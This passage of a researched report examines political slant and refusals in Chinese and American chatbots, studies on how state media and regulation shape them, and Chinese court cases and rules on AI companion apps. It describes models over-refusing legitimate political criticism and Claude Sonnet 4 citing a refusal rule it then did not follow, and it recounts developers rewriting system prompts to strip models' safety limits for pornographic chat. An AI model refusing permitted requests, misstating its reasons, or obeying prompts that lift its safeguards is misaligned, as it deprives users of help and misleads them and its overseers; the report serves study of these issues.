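China's content rules mainly protect the image of China and its government, but CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) found official Chinese positions in answers about many other places. CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, wrote 40 questions on subjects from food to human rights and asked them about 36 countries and Taiwan. The institute tested DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, but not ERNIE.

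When CEIAS asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then mostly discussed China, which it said acts under the "leadership of the Communist Party of China". Kimi gave answers like this to about a third of the questions on sensitive subjects, and DeepSeek to about a quarter. Whether the models answered this way depended much more on the subject of the question than on the country's relations with China. Questions about food, geography and education did not produce such answers, except when they concerned Taiwan.

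Anthropic's model Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer got 0 if it mentioned China only where relevant, and 3 if it barely dealt with the country in question and read like official Chinese rhetoric. The table shows how often each model's answers scored 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive subjects.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
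| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Testing GLM-5 only in English would miss most of the problem. Qwen did well on most subjects, but it failed 86% of the time when asked in English about a country's policy on Taiwan, and 97.5% of the time on questions about Taiwan itself. When asked about Taiwanese food, it first said that "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China".

CEIAS asked each model each question once in each language. It reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various companies that may add their own instructions, so the results may not hold for a copy run on someone's own computer. Some answers about Taiwan policy are also hard to score because many governments accept Beijing's position. The test included no American models, but this matters less than usual because few people would expect one to mention the leadership of the Chinese Communist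 Party when asked about Australia.

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Kimi refused only 11% of English requests about foreign countries, but a model can accept such a request and still give an answer about China.

### How models describe sensitive photographs

Yang and colleagues tested seven small Chinese models that can read images, together with one American and one French model. No ERNIE model was among them. The researchers asked for descriptions of 200 photographs, of which 155 showed subjects that China censors. They also asked about 52 subjects by name, with no picture, and tested altered versions of 14 images. Each model answered every question three times in Chinese and three times in English, giving 21,708 answers in all. Two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then judged every answer. Claude's judgements gave these rates of answers that advanced the official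 account, which for Yang and colleagues could include official vocabulary:

| Models | Question in Chinese | Question in English |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models | 18.7% | 7.1% |
| Two other models | 6.4% | 1.6% |

The gap between Chinese and other models was about 12 percentage points for sensitive pictures and 3 for the rest. When the models had only a name, they gave the official account of 36.5% of the subjects and refused to discuss another 25%. When they were shown pictures of the same subjects, they gave the official account of 9.8% and refused 1.4%. They may simply not have recognised many of the people and events in the pictures.

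Omissions were common in every model, and about 85% of answers either left out facts the researchers expected or got something wrong. In Chinese, the two non-Chinese models failed this test more often than the Chinese ones (92% against 84%). A missing fact is therefore poor evidence of censorship by itself, at least in models this small. Invented or relabelled facts are stronger evidence, since they were involved in 57% of the failures among slanted answers but only 13% among the others.

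A count of refusals would miss most of the slanted answers. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the open refusals but less than 5% of the slanted answers.

### Who decides that an answer is slanted?

People often disagree about whether an answer is slanted. Yang and colleagues had three experts label 200 of the answers. Any two of them agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal, but only 65% of the time on whether it advanced the official account. On average, the experts judged that about 31% of the answers did. Two people who each picked 31% of the answers at random would agree 57% of the time, so the experts agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

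Claude flagged 18 of the 41 answers that most of the experts considered slanted, and wrongly flagged three others. Yang and colleagues conclude that their published rates are probably too low. They also argue that comparisons between groups should still be sound, because missing half of the slanted answers in both groups would leave the ratio of their rates about the same.

That argument fails for the comparison between Chinese and other models, because Claude missed 17 of the 35 slanted answers from the Chinese models and all six from the other models. This made the other models look better than they were. By Claude's count, the Chinese models gave slanted answers 3.2 times as often as the others, but the ratio was only 1.6 by GPT-5.5's count and by the experts' majority view. The effect of language is more certain, since by both judges' counts all nine models gave slanted answers more often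 in Chinese.

A model used as a judge can also be slanted. Claude scored the answers for CEIAS, and Ko used Claude Opus 4.5 as a research assistant and also tested it. Claude models describe China's government more favorably in Chinese, so they might also miss a slant in Chinese text. A second judge from another company helps reveal such errors, but two American models may share some of them.

Every measure of slant also needs a neutral answer for comparison. Noels and colleagues used whatever most of their models mentioned, and most of those models were Western. Yang and colleagues listed the expected facts for each picture, which is easier for others to check, but their judges still had to tell propaganda from error. An early Qwen model described tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a parade full of "grandeur and national pride". The researchers treat this as state-aligned, but a small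 model might simply have confused the scene with one of the many parades held there.

CEIAS had the easiest judgement to make, because readers with very different views of Chinese politics could agree that an answer about Australia shouldn't be mostly about China. The method misses subtler slants, but its results depend less on the scorer's opinions.

### Are refusals giving way to reframing?

The best evidence comes from four successive Qwen models in the photograph study. Length here means the median number of characters, excluding refusals and formatting.

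| Model | Refused | Gave the official account | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Slanted answers became about seven times as common, while refusals fell by roughly half. The share of slanted answers that openly endorsed the official position also rose, from 47% to 75%.

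Both judges found an increase with every new model. But four values in random order would rise or fall steadily in 2 of 24 cases, or about 8% of the time. The newer models also differ in size and design, give longer answers with more room for official phrases, and may recognise more of the people and events in the pictures. So Alibaba could have seen part of this increase without changing its political training.

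Wenxin Yiyan also seems to have moved from refusing to answer towards giving long official accounts between 2023 and 2025. But the teams that tested it each asked different questions, so nobody has measured the change.

Some newer models still refuse or block many questions. Qwen3 Max returned errors for several of Ko's questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?" Liu and colleagues found many open refusals in 2026, especially in English, and evasive answers in Chinese. Alibaba's small image models have fairly clearly shifted to reframing, but there isn't enough evidence to call this a trend across Chinese companies.

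If the shift is real, it makes censorship harder to notice, because a fluent description of a "training centre" gives users no reason to look elsewhere.

### Does every model carry its makers' outlook?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, argue that no model is politically neutral. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 public figures in whichever of six languages each model supported. They then gave each model its own descriptions in a new conversation and had it rate how favourable the writer seemed towards each person.

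American models writing in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models writing in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. Wenxin Yiyan rated supporters of central planning more highly than other Chinese models did. It was also more favourable to China and Russia, while Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu adapts its model to Chinese customers, while Alibaba also wants to compete abroad.

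They conclude that deciding what counts as neutral is itself a political judgement, and that governments could abuse rules that require neutrality. They would prefer a choice of models with different outlooks and more openness about how companies train them. This is a good reason not to treat American answers as the neutral standard, but some answers are still less accurate than others. In Pan and Xu's tests, one Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, which is wrong from any political point of view.

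Ryan and colleagues argue that intent sets the Chinese case apart. In their view, harm from AI in democracies usually comes from neglect or commercial pressure, while China's government designs its controls to protect its own power. But intent is hard to establish from a model's answers, and other governments also try to influence AI. Ryan and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 order by President Trump that calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

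Chinese law also limits how much competitors' answers can differ. Americans who dislike Grok's politics can switch to Gemini, and Chinese users can also choose between companies with somewhat different outlooks, as the comparison of Baidu and Alibaba shows. But no company can lawfully offer the Chinese public a chatbot that supports Taiwan's independence, so users who switch from Wenxin Yiyan to a domestic rival won't get another view on that subject.

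## Do the rules cause these differences, or does the training text?

Both probably do, but they affect different things. State media make up enough of the Chinese text on the web to push even American models towards Beijing's view when people write to them in Chinese. But training text doesn't easily explain why Chinese models also refuse so many requests about China in English. The most likely reason is that their developers are complying with the content rules, although no study has yet separated the effect of the rules from other differences between Chinese and American models.

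### Five possible causes

At least five causes could produce refusals and slanted answers, and several may be at work in the same model. Each leads to different predictions:

| Possible cause | What we should see if it matters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies comply with the rules | Refusals and official phrases on banned subjects, in models for the Chinese public, increasing when the rules get stricter | The same behaviour before the rules, or in models the rules don't cover |
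| Companies play safe because the rules are vague | Refusals of harmless requests that are close to a banned subject | Refusals that stop where the written bans stop |
| Censors and state media shaped the training text | Gaps and official phrases, mostly in Chinese, in models from any country and before any later training | An equally strong slant in English, or none in the base model |
| Ordinary safety training spreads to politics | Refusals wherever a political request could put someone in danger | Refusals about China only, or of requests that put nobody at risk |
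| Companies suit their customers or share their outlook | Answers that please the home audience, even on subjects the rules don't mention | Restrictions that drive customers away |

The state influences at least three of these. Censors were removing Chinese posts and pages long before 2023, and the safety standard now limits how much banned material companies may collect for training. If training text turns out to matter, the rules for chatbots don't fully explain the differences, but the state may still be responsible.

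Refusals with different causes can look the same. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reserves the word "censorship" for refusals that researchers can trace to the political sensitivity of a request, rather than to ethical concerns or a lack of knowledge. To trace them, researchers have to compare requests that differ in sensitivity but not in harm. *InfoOps Bench* therefore uses critical claims that are true, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 protests, so a refusal to repeat one can't be explained as a safeguard against falsehood.

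### Censored text before chatbots

The argument about training text is older than the Interim Measures. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is blocked in China, with its main substitute there, Baidu Baike. Baike had 16 million entries in 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese-language Wikipedia, which made it attractive to developers who needed Chinese text. Baidu reviews every edit before publication, and editors may cite only government media on pages about national leaders or the military. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry called "June Fourth Movement", they got an error message.

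They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of 300 numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. For each political word *t*, they calculated how much closer it was to a set of positive words, *p*, than to a set of negative words, *q*, using cosine similarity:

s(t) = average of cos(t, p) − average of cos(t, q)

They then divided the difference between the two encyclopedias' average scores by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

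One test used positive words for stability and prosperity and negative words for chaos and decline. In Baike's text, democracy (−0.50), freedom (−0.62) and collective action (−0.66) were closer to the negative words than in Wikipedia's, and the Communist Party was much closer to the positive ones (+1.05). With a general list of favourable and unfavourable words, the differences for freedom and collective action almost disappeared, at 0.06 and −0.09. So Baike's text linked freedom with disorder, as Party propaganda does, but not with bad things in general.

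Yang and Roberts also tested whether this affects a practical task by training programs to sort news headlines into positive and negative, changing only the source of the embeddings. The programs were about equally accurate overall but made different mistakes. One headline reported that Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped Hong Kong could become as democratic as Taiwan. Human readers and a program that used Wikipedia labelled it positive, but a program that used Baike labelled it negative. The differences were smaller in the most accurate type of program.

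Baike and Wikipedia differ in their editors and readers as well as their censors, and Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of censorship. They expected censored training text to affect newer language models too, including ERNIE. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) extends the argument to AI built in democracies, where developers also collect text from authoritarian states.

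### State media in the training text

Both researchers then joined Waight and others to write *State media control influences large language models*, which tests the idea on chatbots in six linked studies. The team began with two collections of Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and the other 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

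In the first study, the researchers searched for copies of these articles in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. A program compared sequences of five words and found matches in 3.1 million of the roughly 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For pages about football and the weather, it was close to the overall average.

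This is 41 times as many documents as CulturaX contains from Chinese-language Wikipedia's own website. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts copies on other sites for state media but not for Wikipedia. When the team also searched for copied Wikipedia text, they found one-twelfth as many matches as for state media. Only 12% of the documents that matched state media came from known government or news sites, so a company that blocked those sites would keep most of this material.

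OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training text, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for signs of it in their models' output. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state media, gave five models the first half of each and checked how closely the completions matched the originals. The models produced near-copies of 3% to almost 10% of the endings, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The phrases were therefore probably in the training text, but this doesn't show that they changed the models' answers about politics.

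### What state media did to a model's answers

For the third study, the team further trained Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from the American company Meta. They chose it because Meta had trained it on very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary web pages. They then trained every copy on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

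All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was the more favourable one almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from no change. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China "is a democratic country". The training also affected answers in other languages, especially those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

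This experiment shows that training on state media can change a model's answers, but it probably overstates the effect on commercial models. The articles were added near the end of Llama 2's training, and models tend to retain text better when it comes late in training. Developers ordinarily mix such articles with trillions of other words.

### American models in Chinese and English

If state media affect commercial models, the effect should be stronger in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, which had been translated into the same language so that they would not know the original language of each. For questions about China, they judged the answer originally written in Chinese more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

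When an AI model judged the answers, the gap appeared in two GPT models and two Claude models, and it was wider in the larger model of each pair. It also appeared when Waight and colleagues used questions about Xi or the Party that people had asked online. Answers in Chinese were often more favourable to Russia and North Korea too, but not clearly more favourable to Britain or the United States. So the models weren't simply more polite about every government in Chinese.

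The sixth study covered 37 countries outside China, such as Vietnam and Poland, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The team asked the models about each country in its own language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. The pattern was the same when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English. These countries also differ in wealth and in how much their people publish online, so the pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers acknowledge the same limit in each study by itself and base their conclusion on all six together.

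Their findings matter outside China because no Chinese rule binds OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't offer their chatbots to the Chinese public. A user can't avoid this influence by choosing an American model, and it would remain even if the CAC repealed the Interim Measures. Waight and colleagues also worry that governments now have more reason to fill the web with free articles, while independent newspapers charge readers and sue AI companies that use their work. A developer could hide the gap between languages by translating every question into English first, but the state's text would still be in the training data.

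When the team compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. DeepSeek may have used more Chinese training text than OpenAI did, but such a large gap in English suggests that DeepSeek also trained R1 to answer this way.

### American models that won't criticise some leaders

Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) compares these findings with a report that American models often refuse to criticise authoritarian governments. The figures come from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board is a group of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded through an independent trust.

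The study tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek in March 2026, with requests sent in English from Australia and the cloud providers' optional filters off. The requests concerned five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). Researchers asked each model for protest flyers and satirical poems, for opinions, and for texts that justified or joked about violence, and collected 13,524 replies.

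The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the other places. The table shows how many times three American models refused when given five requests for a flyer against a named leader.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
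| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes justified a refusal by citing a rule against targeting any political leader, then wrote the flyer against Trump. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model refused.

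Safety training is a plausible cause. Most of the models refused to write flyers more often than poems, and a flyer is more likely to get someone arrested. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the other places. But the people asking were in Australia, where such flyers are legal, and Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other four free places. It may have been reacting to how contentious the subject is as well as to any danger.

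These refusals aren't inevitable. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for flyers and poems, and GPT-5.2 refused 24% for one group of places and 23% for the other. The gap between the groups also disappeared when researchers asked for opinions or for texts about violence.

The test makes refusal rates look like weaker evidence about Chinese rules. DeepSeek-R1 refused 30% of the flyers and poems about restrictive places, the same as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick and about half as many as Claude Sonnet 4. The opinions set DeepSeek apart much more clearly. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions on China's leaders and institutions were favourable, as were 84% of R1's, compared with 3% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 2% of Grok 4 Fast's. Only 2% of R1's opinions on Turkey's leaders and institutions were favourable. General caution about repressive countries can't explain why R1 treated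 the two countries so differently.

### What each comparison rules out

Comparing a model's answers in different languages helps show how much training text could explain. Pan and Xu found that language mattered much less than a model's country of origin, so Chinese-language text can't be the main reason for the refusals they measured. The slant in American models, by contrast, depends heavily on language, as we would expect if it came from training text.

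Pan and Xu's comparison of more and less sensitive subjects rules out a general lack of skill or money as the cause. They also use it to argue that differences in training text are not the cause, but this is less convincing. Censors and state media concentrate on the same sensitive subjects, as the high match rates for political keywords show, so a model that had merely learned from censored text could also do worse on those subjects and perform normally on the rest.

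Comparing releases before and after August 2023 would be the most direct test, but there is little evidence to compare. Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM, released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far fewer of their questions than the later Chinese models. But ChatGLM came from a different company with academic roots, which may have had other priorities. Wenxin Yiyan was already avoiding questions about Tiananmen in March 2023, before the CAC had published even a draft of the Measures, so the Measures may have increased such refusals but didn't start them. Baidu already had to follow older content rules and expected to need approval.

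Liu and colleagues came closest to ruling out ordinary safety training as the explanation by changing only the country in a request. Concern for users in China may still explain some of the gap. Liu and colleagues also caution that developers from different countries differ in their training data and methods as well as their laws, and comparing models by country can't separate the effects of each.

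The effects of customers' preferences and the law are hard to separate because a company's domestic customers live under the government that regulates it. Noels and colleagues found that models from China, Russia and the West all withheld some political information, mostly in ways that suited the provider's domestic audience. In China, commercial motives or the rules could explain this. Commercial motives are a less plausible explanation for refusals in English, which make Chinese models less useful to foreign customers. Doubao and Qwen have the same regulator but refuse at different rates, which suggests that Chinese companies have some freedom of choice.

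DeepSeek's own models provide better evidence about when the restrictions arise. V3 and R1 share a pretrained model, but V3 censored far fewer of the same questions, so their common training text can't be the main cause of R1's censorship. Ko also attributes the censorship to R1's training, arguing that it persists across languages and passes to models distilled from R1. The argument about distilled models is weak, because Naseh and colleagues found almost none of R1's open censorship in the six they tested.

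Compliance with the rules is the best explanation for most of R1's censorship and for the strong reaction to China in the other Chinese models. Caution probably explains why they also refuse plain criticism that the old censors allowed. But V3 and R1 were subject to the same rules, so companies evidently have considerable room to decide how to comply.

### How a study could isolate the rules

One approach is to compare successive models from the same companies on either side of a rule change. Researchers would put the same questions to foreign models from the same period, to allow for changes that affected the whole industry:

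effect = (Chinese after − Chinese before) − (foreign after − foreign before)

If refusals rose from 10% to 35% in the Chinese models and from 2% to 4% in the foreign ones, the estimated effect of the rule would be 25 − 2, or 23 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the rule. Repeating the calculation with harmless questions would help check that assumption. Companies may act before a rule takes effect, so the "before" models should predate the rule's first draft.

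A loosened rule would be an especially useful test, because a general increase in caution couldn't explain a fall in official phrases. The safety standard of November 2025 dropped the requirement to guide models towards "positive" content. If companies had been adding such content mainly to meet that requirement, their later models should produce less of it. No change would be harder to interpret, because the general duty to uphold core socialist values still applies.

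Another approach is to compare a base model with its finished version, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) does with Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers adjusted the base model until its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, matched those of the finished model on harmless material. The match also held for other prompts, except politically sensitive ones about China. The same procedure on Llama 2 produced no such exception. This suggests that Alibaba's later training introduced the difference, but it doesn't show whether the company intended it.

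Researchers can also search for the part of a model that produces official answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal pattern linked to Chinese government positions in Qwen3 and in a model distilled from R1. It also describes a test of how this pattern affects answers to 30 neutral questions. Such a pattern could come from state media or from later training, so researchers would need to check whether the base model already has it.

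The Base and Preview versions of ERNIE 5.5 Flash would allow a similar study of Baidu. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so researchers could give both versions the start of a sentence, such as "On 4 June 1989, troops in Beijing", and compare the probabilities each assigns to different endings. If only Preview gave low probability to endings that mention the killings, the likely cause would be Baidu's later training. If both did, the cause would probably be the pretraining text, which Baidu also has to filter under the safety standard. Testing sentences about other countries, and the base and later-trained versions of an American model, would help separate political restrictions from ordinary safety training.

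Even a clear result wouldn't show why Baidu trained the model that way. The best evidence of its reasons would be the instructions Baidu gives its raters and the questions it wants the model to refuse. Companies have to submit both to the regulator when they file a service, but they don't normally publish them.

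## How do the rules affect fiction, companion chat and the labelling of machine-written text?

People mostly ask chatbots for things unrelated to politics, such as a love story, company, or an article they can post under their own name. The harshest penalties in this area are for sexual content. Chinese courts have imprisoned developers whose apps produced obscene material, even when it appeared only in private chats. Since July 2026, the rules have also barred companies from offering virtual partners to minors. Companies have had to label what their models write since September 2025, although a user can remove the label from plain text in seconds.

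### The Alien Chat case

Alien Chat was a companion app whose members chatted with AI characters. Its developers began work in May 2023 and released it that June. They had no model of their own, so the app sent conversations to foreign language models with hidden instructions (a system prompt). Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that the developers connected these models without a security assessment or registration. The developers attracted users with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the characters' creators.

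A user reported the app, and in April 2024 the police detained two of the people behind it. By then it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected 3.63 million yuan (about US$520,000) in membership fees, according to the judgment quoted by Yangtse Evening Post, a Nanjing newspaper.

China's Criminal Law punishes people who produce or disseminate obscene material for profit. It exempts works of artistic value that contain erotic passages, which helps novelists more than chat app operators. The police took 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classed 3,618 of them (29%) as obscene. The obscene chats came from 141 of the 150 users.

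In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. The court relied heavily on the system prompt, which said the model could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The developers had also reviewed only the characters' backgrounds, not what the users and the model wrote to each other. The court cited the Interim Measures, which make a provider responsible as the producer of its output, and found that the developers had played a decisive part in creating the content.

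Both developers appealed. The higher court heard the case on 14 January 2026 but adjourned to consider whether to call technical experts. It held a second hearing on 21 May. On 3 December it changed the conviction to producing *and disseminating* obscene material for profit and left the sentences unchanged. Beijing News reported the judgment as final.

The authorities had disagreed about the charge from the beginning. The police first investigated the app for illegal use of information networks. Prosecutors then charged the developers with dissemination, the first court convicted them of production, and the appeal court chose both. Dissemination is the harder charge to understand, because each reply went only to the person who had asked for it. The first court accepted that the chats lacked the features of dissemination, and the first news reports of the appeal judgment did not explain why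 the higher court disagreed. Its reasons matter to other companies, because if sending a reply to a single user counts as dissemination, they can't use the privacy of a chat as a defence.

### Who is the author of an obscene chat?

Zhou Xiaoyang, a defence lawyer in the case, argued that the users had steered the conversations towards sex, and asked what harm a private chat had done to anyone. He also said that his client had edited the prompt to make the characters more intelligent and responsive, and that foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway (South China Morning Post, *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026).

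Zhou wanted an experiment to find out whether the same prompt would always lead to obscene text, which could have tested part of his argument. Experts could have sent the same user messages to the same model many times, with and without the developers' prompt, and compared how often the replies were obscene. If the rates were similar, the prompt would have made little difference. But that wouldn't have settled what the developers intended, since by Zhou's own account the prompt told the model to expect "graphic violence, dark topics and explicit sexual content".

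Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that developers only provide a tool and at most help users generate pornography. Yan questioned punishing the helpers when nobody has charged the users. This objection is strong if the developers are accomplices, because an accomplice normally assists somebody else's crime, but weaker if they are the producers. The offence also requires a profit motive, which the developers had and people chatting for their own pleasure did not.

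Another Chinese court has rejected the argument that users make the content. A former AI programmer at a large games company, identified only as Zheng, built a sex chatbot with five others and launched it on a foreign platform in January 2025. They rewrote the system prompt to get past the model's safety restrictions. Users paid to choose a character, exchanged erotic messages with it and could spend points on pictures. The service produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 moving ones, but took in only about 170,000 yuan.

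The court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, found that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built. It concluded that the defendants controlled the output in substance and had therefore produced it. All six received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed. In the account carried by Xinhua, the judge Zhu Zhanglin said courts should still distinguish private exchanges from public distribution when sentencing. Zhu also wanted them to allow for how easily AI produces large numbers of images, so that a high count would not automatically mean a long sentence.

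In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court confirmed in guidance that people who use AI to make, sell or spread obscene material can face criminal charges, China News Service reported. That leaves open who counts as the maker when a user and a developer both contribute. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports a July ruling that held users responsible.

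The courts found that both sets of developers had deliberately weakened a model's restrictions. The convictions therefore don't mean that Baidu's engineers would go to prison if somebody tricked Wenxin Yiyan into writing a sex scene. They are more worrying for a small company that wants to offer romance for adults, because neither judgment sets out how explicit a love story may be. Zhou thought that regulators should have started with a warning, especially as the developers had not built the underlying model. Wang Xiaohua, a law scholar in Shanghai, took a stricter view. In *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026), Wang calls for stronger oversight of developers and says that companion apps should control their prompt settings during development.

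### Sex, violence and ghosts in ordinary stories

Some developers responded to the arrests by lengthening their lists of sensitive words, strengthening their filters and inviting users to try to get sexual or violent content past them, according to Beijing News reporting cited by South China Morning Post. These changes are likely to affect harmless fiction too, because a keyword filter that looks for weapons and blood can't easily tell a detective story from a threat. Even DeepSeek's review system, which doesn't rely on keywords alone, sharply increased refusals in the company's own tests.

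The written bans allow some fiction that a nervous company might still block. The Interim Measures prohibit violent and obscene content without saying how much violence a story may contain. The 2026 rules on companion services are a little more specific and prohibit content that spreads violence or incites crime. A lawyer could reasonably defend a story about a murder investigation, since it doesn't incite anyone to commit murder.

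The 2020 rules on online content forbid promoting "feudal superstition", an official term for beliefs such as fortune-telling, but neither set of rules mentions ghosts or magic. A company could apply the ban to a chatbot that sells horoscopes and allow ghost stories, or block both to be safe.

The companion rules ban "historical nihilism", the Party's name for accounts of the past that undermine its own. A role-play set during the Cultural Revolution could break this rule even if it contained no sex or violence. The CAC's April 2026 campaign also targeted AI content that distorts classic literature, so even a comic retelling of an old novel may be risky.

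Press accounts give a rather different impression of what companion apps allow. City News Service's March opinion piece *Soft Porn-spewing Chatbots Need to Shut Up* (2026) criticises the app Cos Love, where the user could talk to the younger brother of her character's current partner, and describes a plot about being in love with a sister-in-law. Suggestive stories were evidently still available almost two years after the Alien Chat arrests, but this is one writer's experience of a few characters, and the writer was looking for material to criticise.

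Such anecdotes are an even poorer guide to the limits on murder mysteries and ghost stories, since a chatbot that refuses one plot may accept a slightly different one. Researchers could measure these limits much as Liu and colleagues measured political refusals, by asking several chatbots for the same story and changing only how violent it is or whether the ghost turns out to be real. They would have to read the stories as well as count refusals, because a model can also comply with the rules by ending the scene early or having the murderer repent.

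### What the companion rules require

In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to form a continuing emotional connection with the user. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC had published a draft in December 2025, and people still cite several of its requirements as if they were law. The table compares the draft with the final text, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法*.

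| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any that imitate a person and interact emotionally with users | Only those with continuing emotional interaction; customer service, work and study tools without it are exempt |
| Users under 18 | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners, relatives or other close relationships |
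| Users under 14 | No separate age limit | Other companion services need a guardian's consent |
| Two hours of continuous use | A reminder to pause | A reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| Leaving the chat | An easy exit, and the service must stop on request | The same, and the service may not hold the user back by carrying on the conversation |
| A user who threatens suicide | A human takes over the chat, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider steps in with help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
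| Older users | Providers may not imitate their relatives | No such ban |
| Fines set by the rules | None | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health |

Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the final version as softer overall but stricter on children. The change to human takeover, for example, helps companies, because a service with millions of users would need staff ready at any hour to join a conversation, whereas software can offer help and alert an emergency contact. Fines are an exception to the softening. The CAC added them after the draft, although it had removed fines from the Interim Measures in 2023.

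The ban on close virtual relationships covers everyone under 18, so a 16-year-old can't have a virtual girlfriend even with a parent's consent. Consent matters only when children under 14 use other kinds of companion. Such a companion might be a cartoon animal that asks about the child's day, as long as it doesn't act as a family member.

The two-hour reminder applies to adults too, but users can close it and continue the session. If the provider notices signs of dependence, it must also remind the user, for instance in a pop-up window, that a machine is writing the replies.

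Providers must assess the safety of a companion service when they launch it, when they add companion features to an existing product, and when new technology changes it substantially. They must also assess it if it has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or if it might endanger national security or the public interest. The user thresholds are the same as in the draft. Small services still need an assessment at launch, so Alien Chat's developers would have needed one under these rules, even though its 116,000 registered users were far below the one-million threshold.

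The provider sends its report to the provincial office of the CAC. It covers matters such as training data, users' ages, the time they spend on the service and how the provider handles emergencies. App stores must check that the assessment exists before listing the app.

### A rule against flattery

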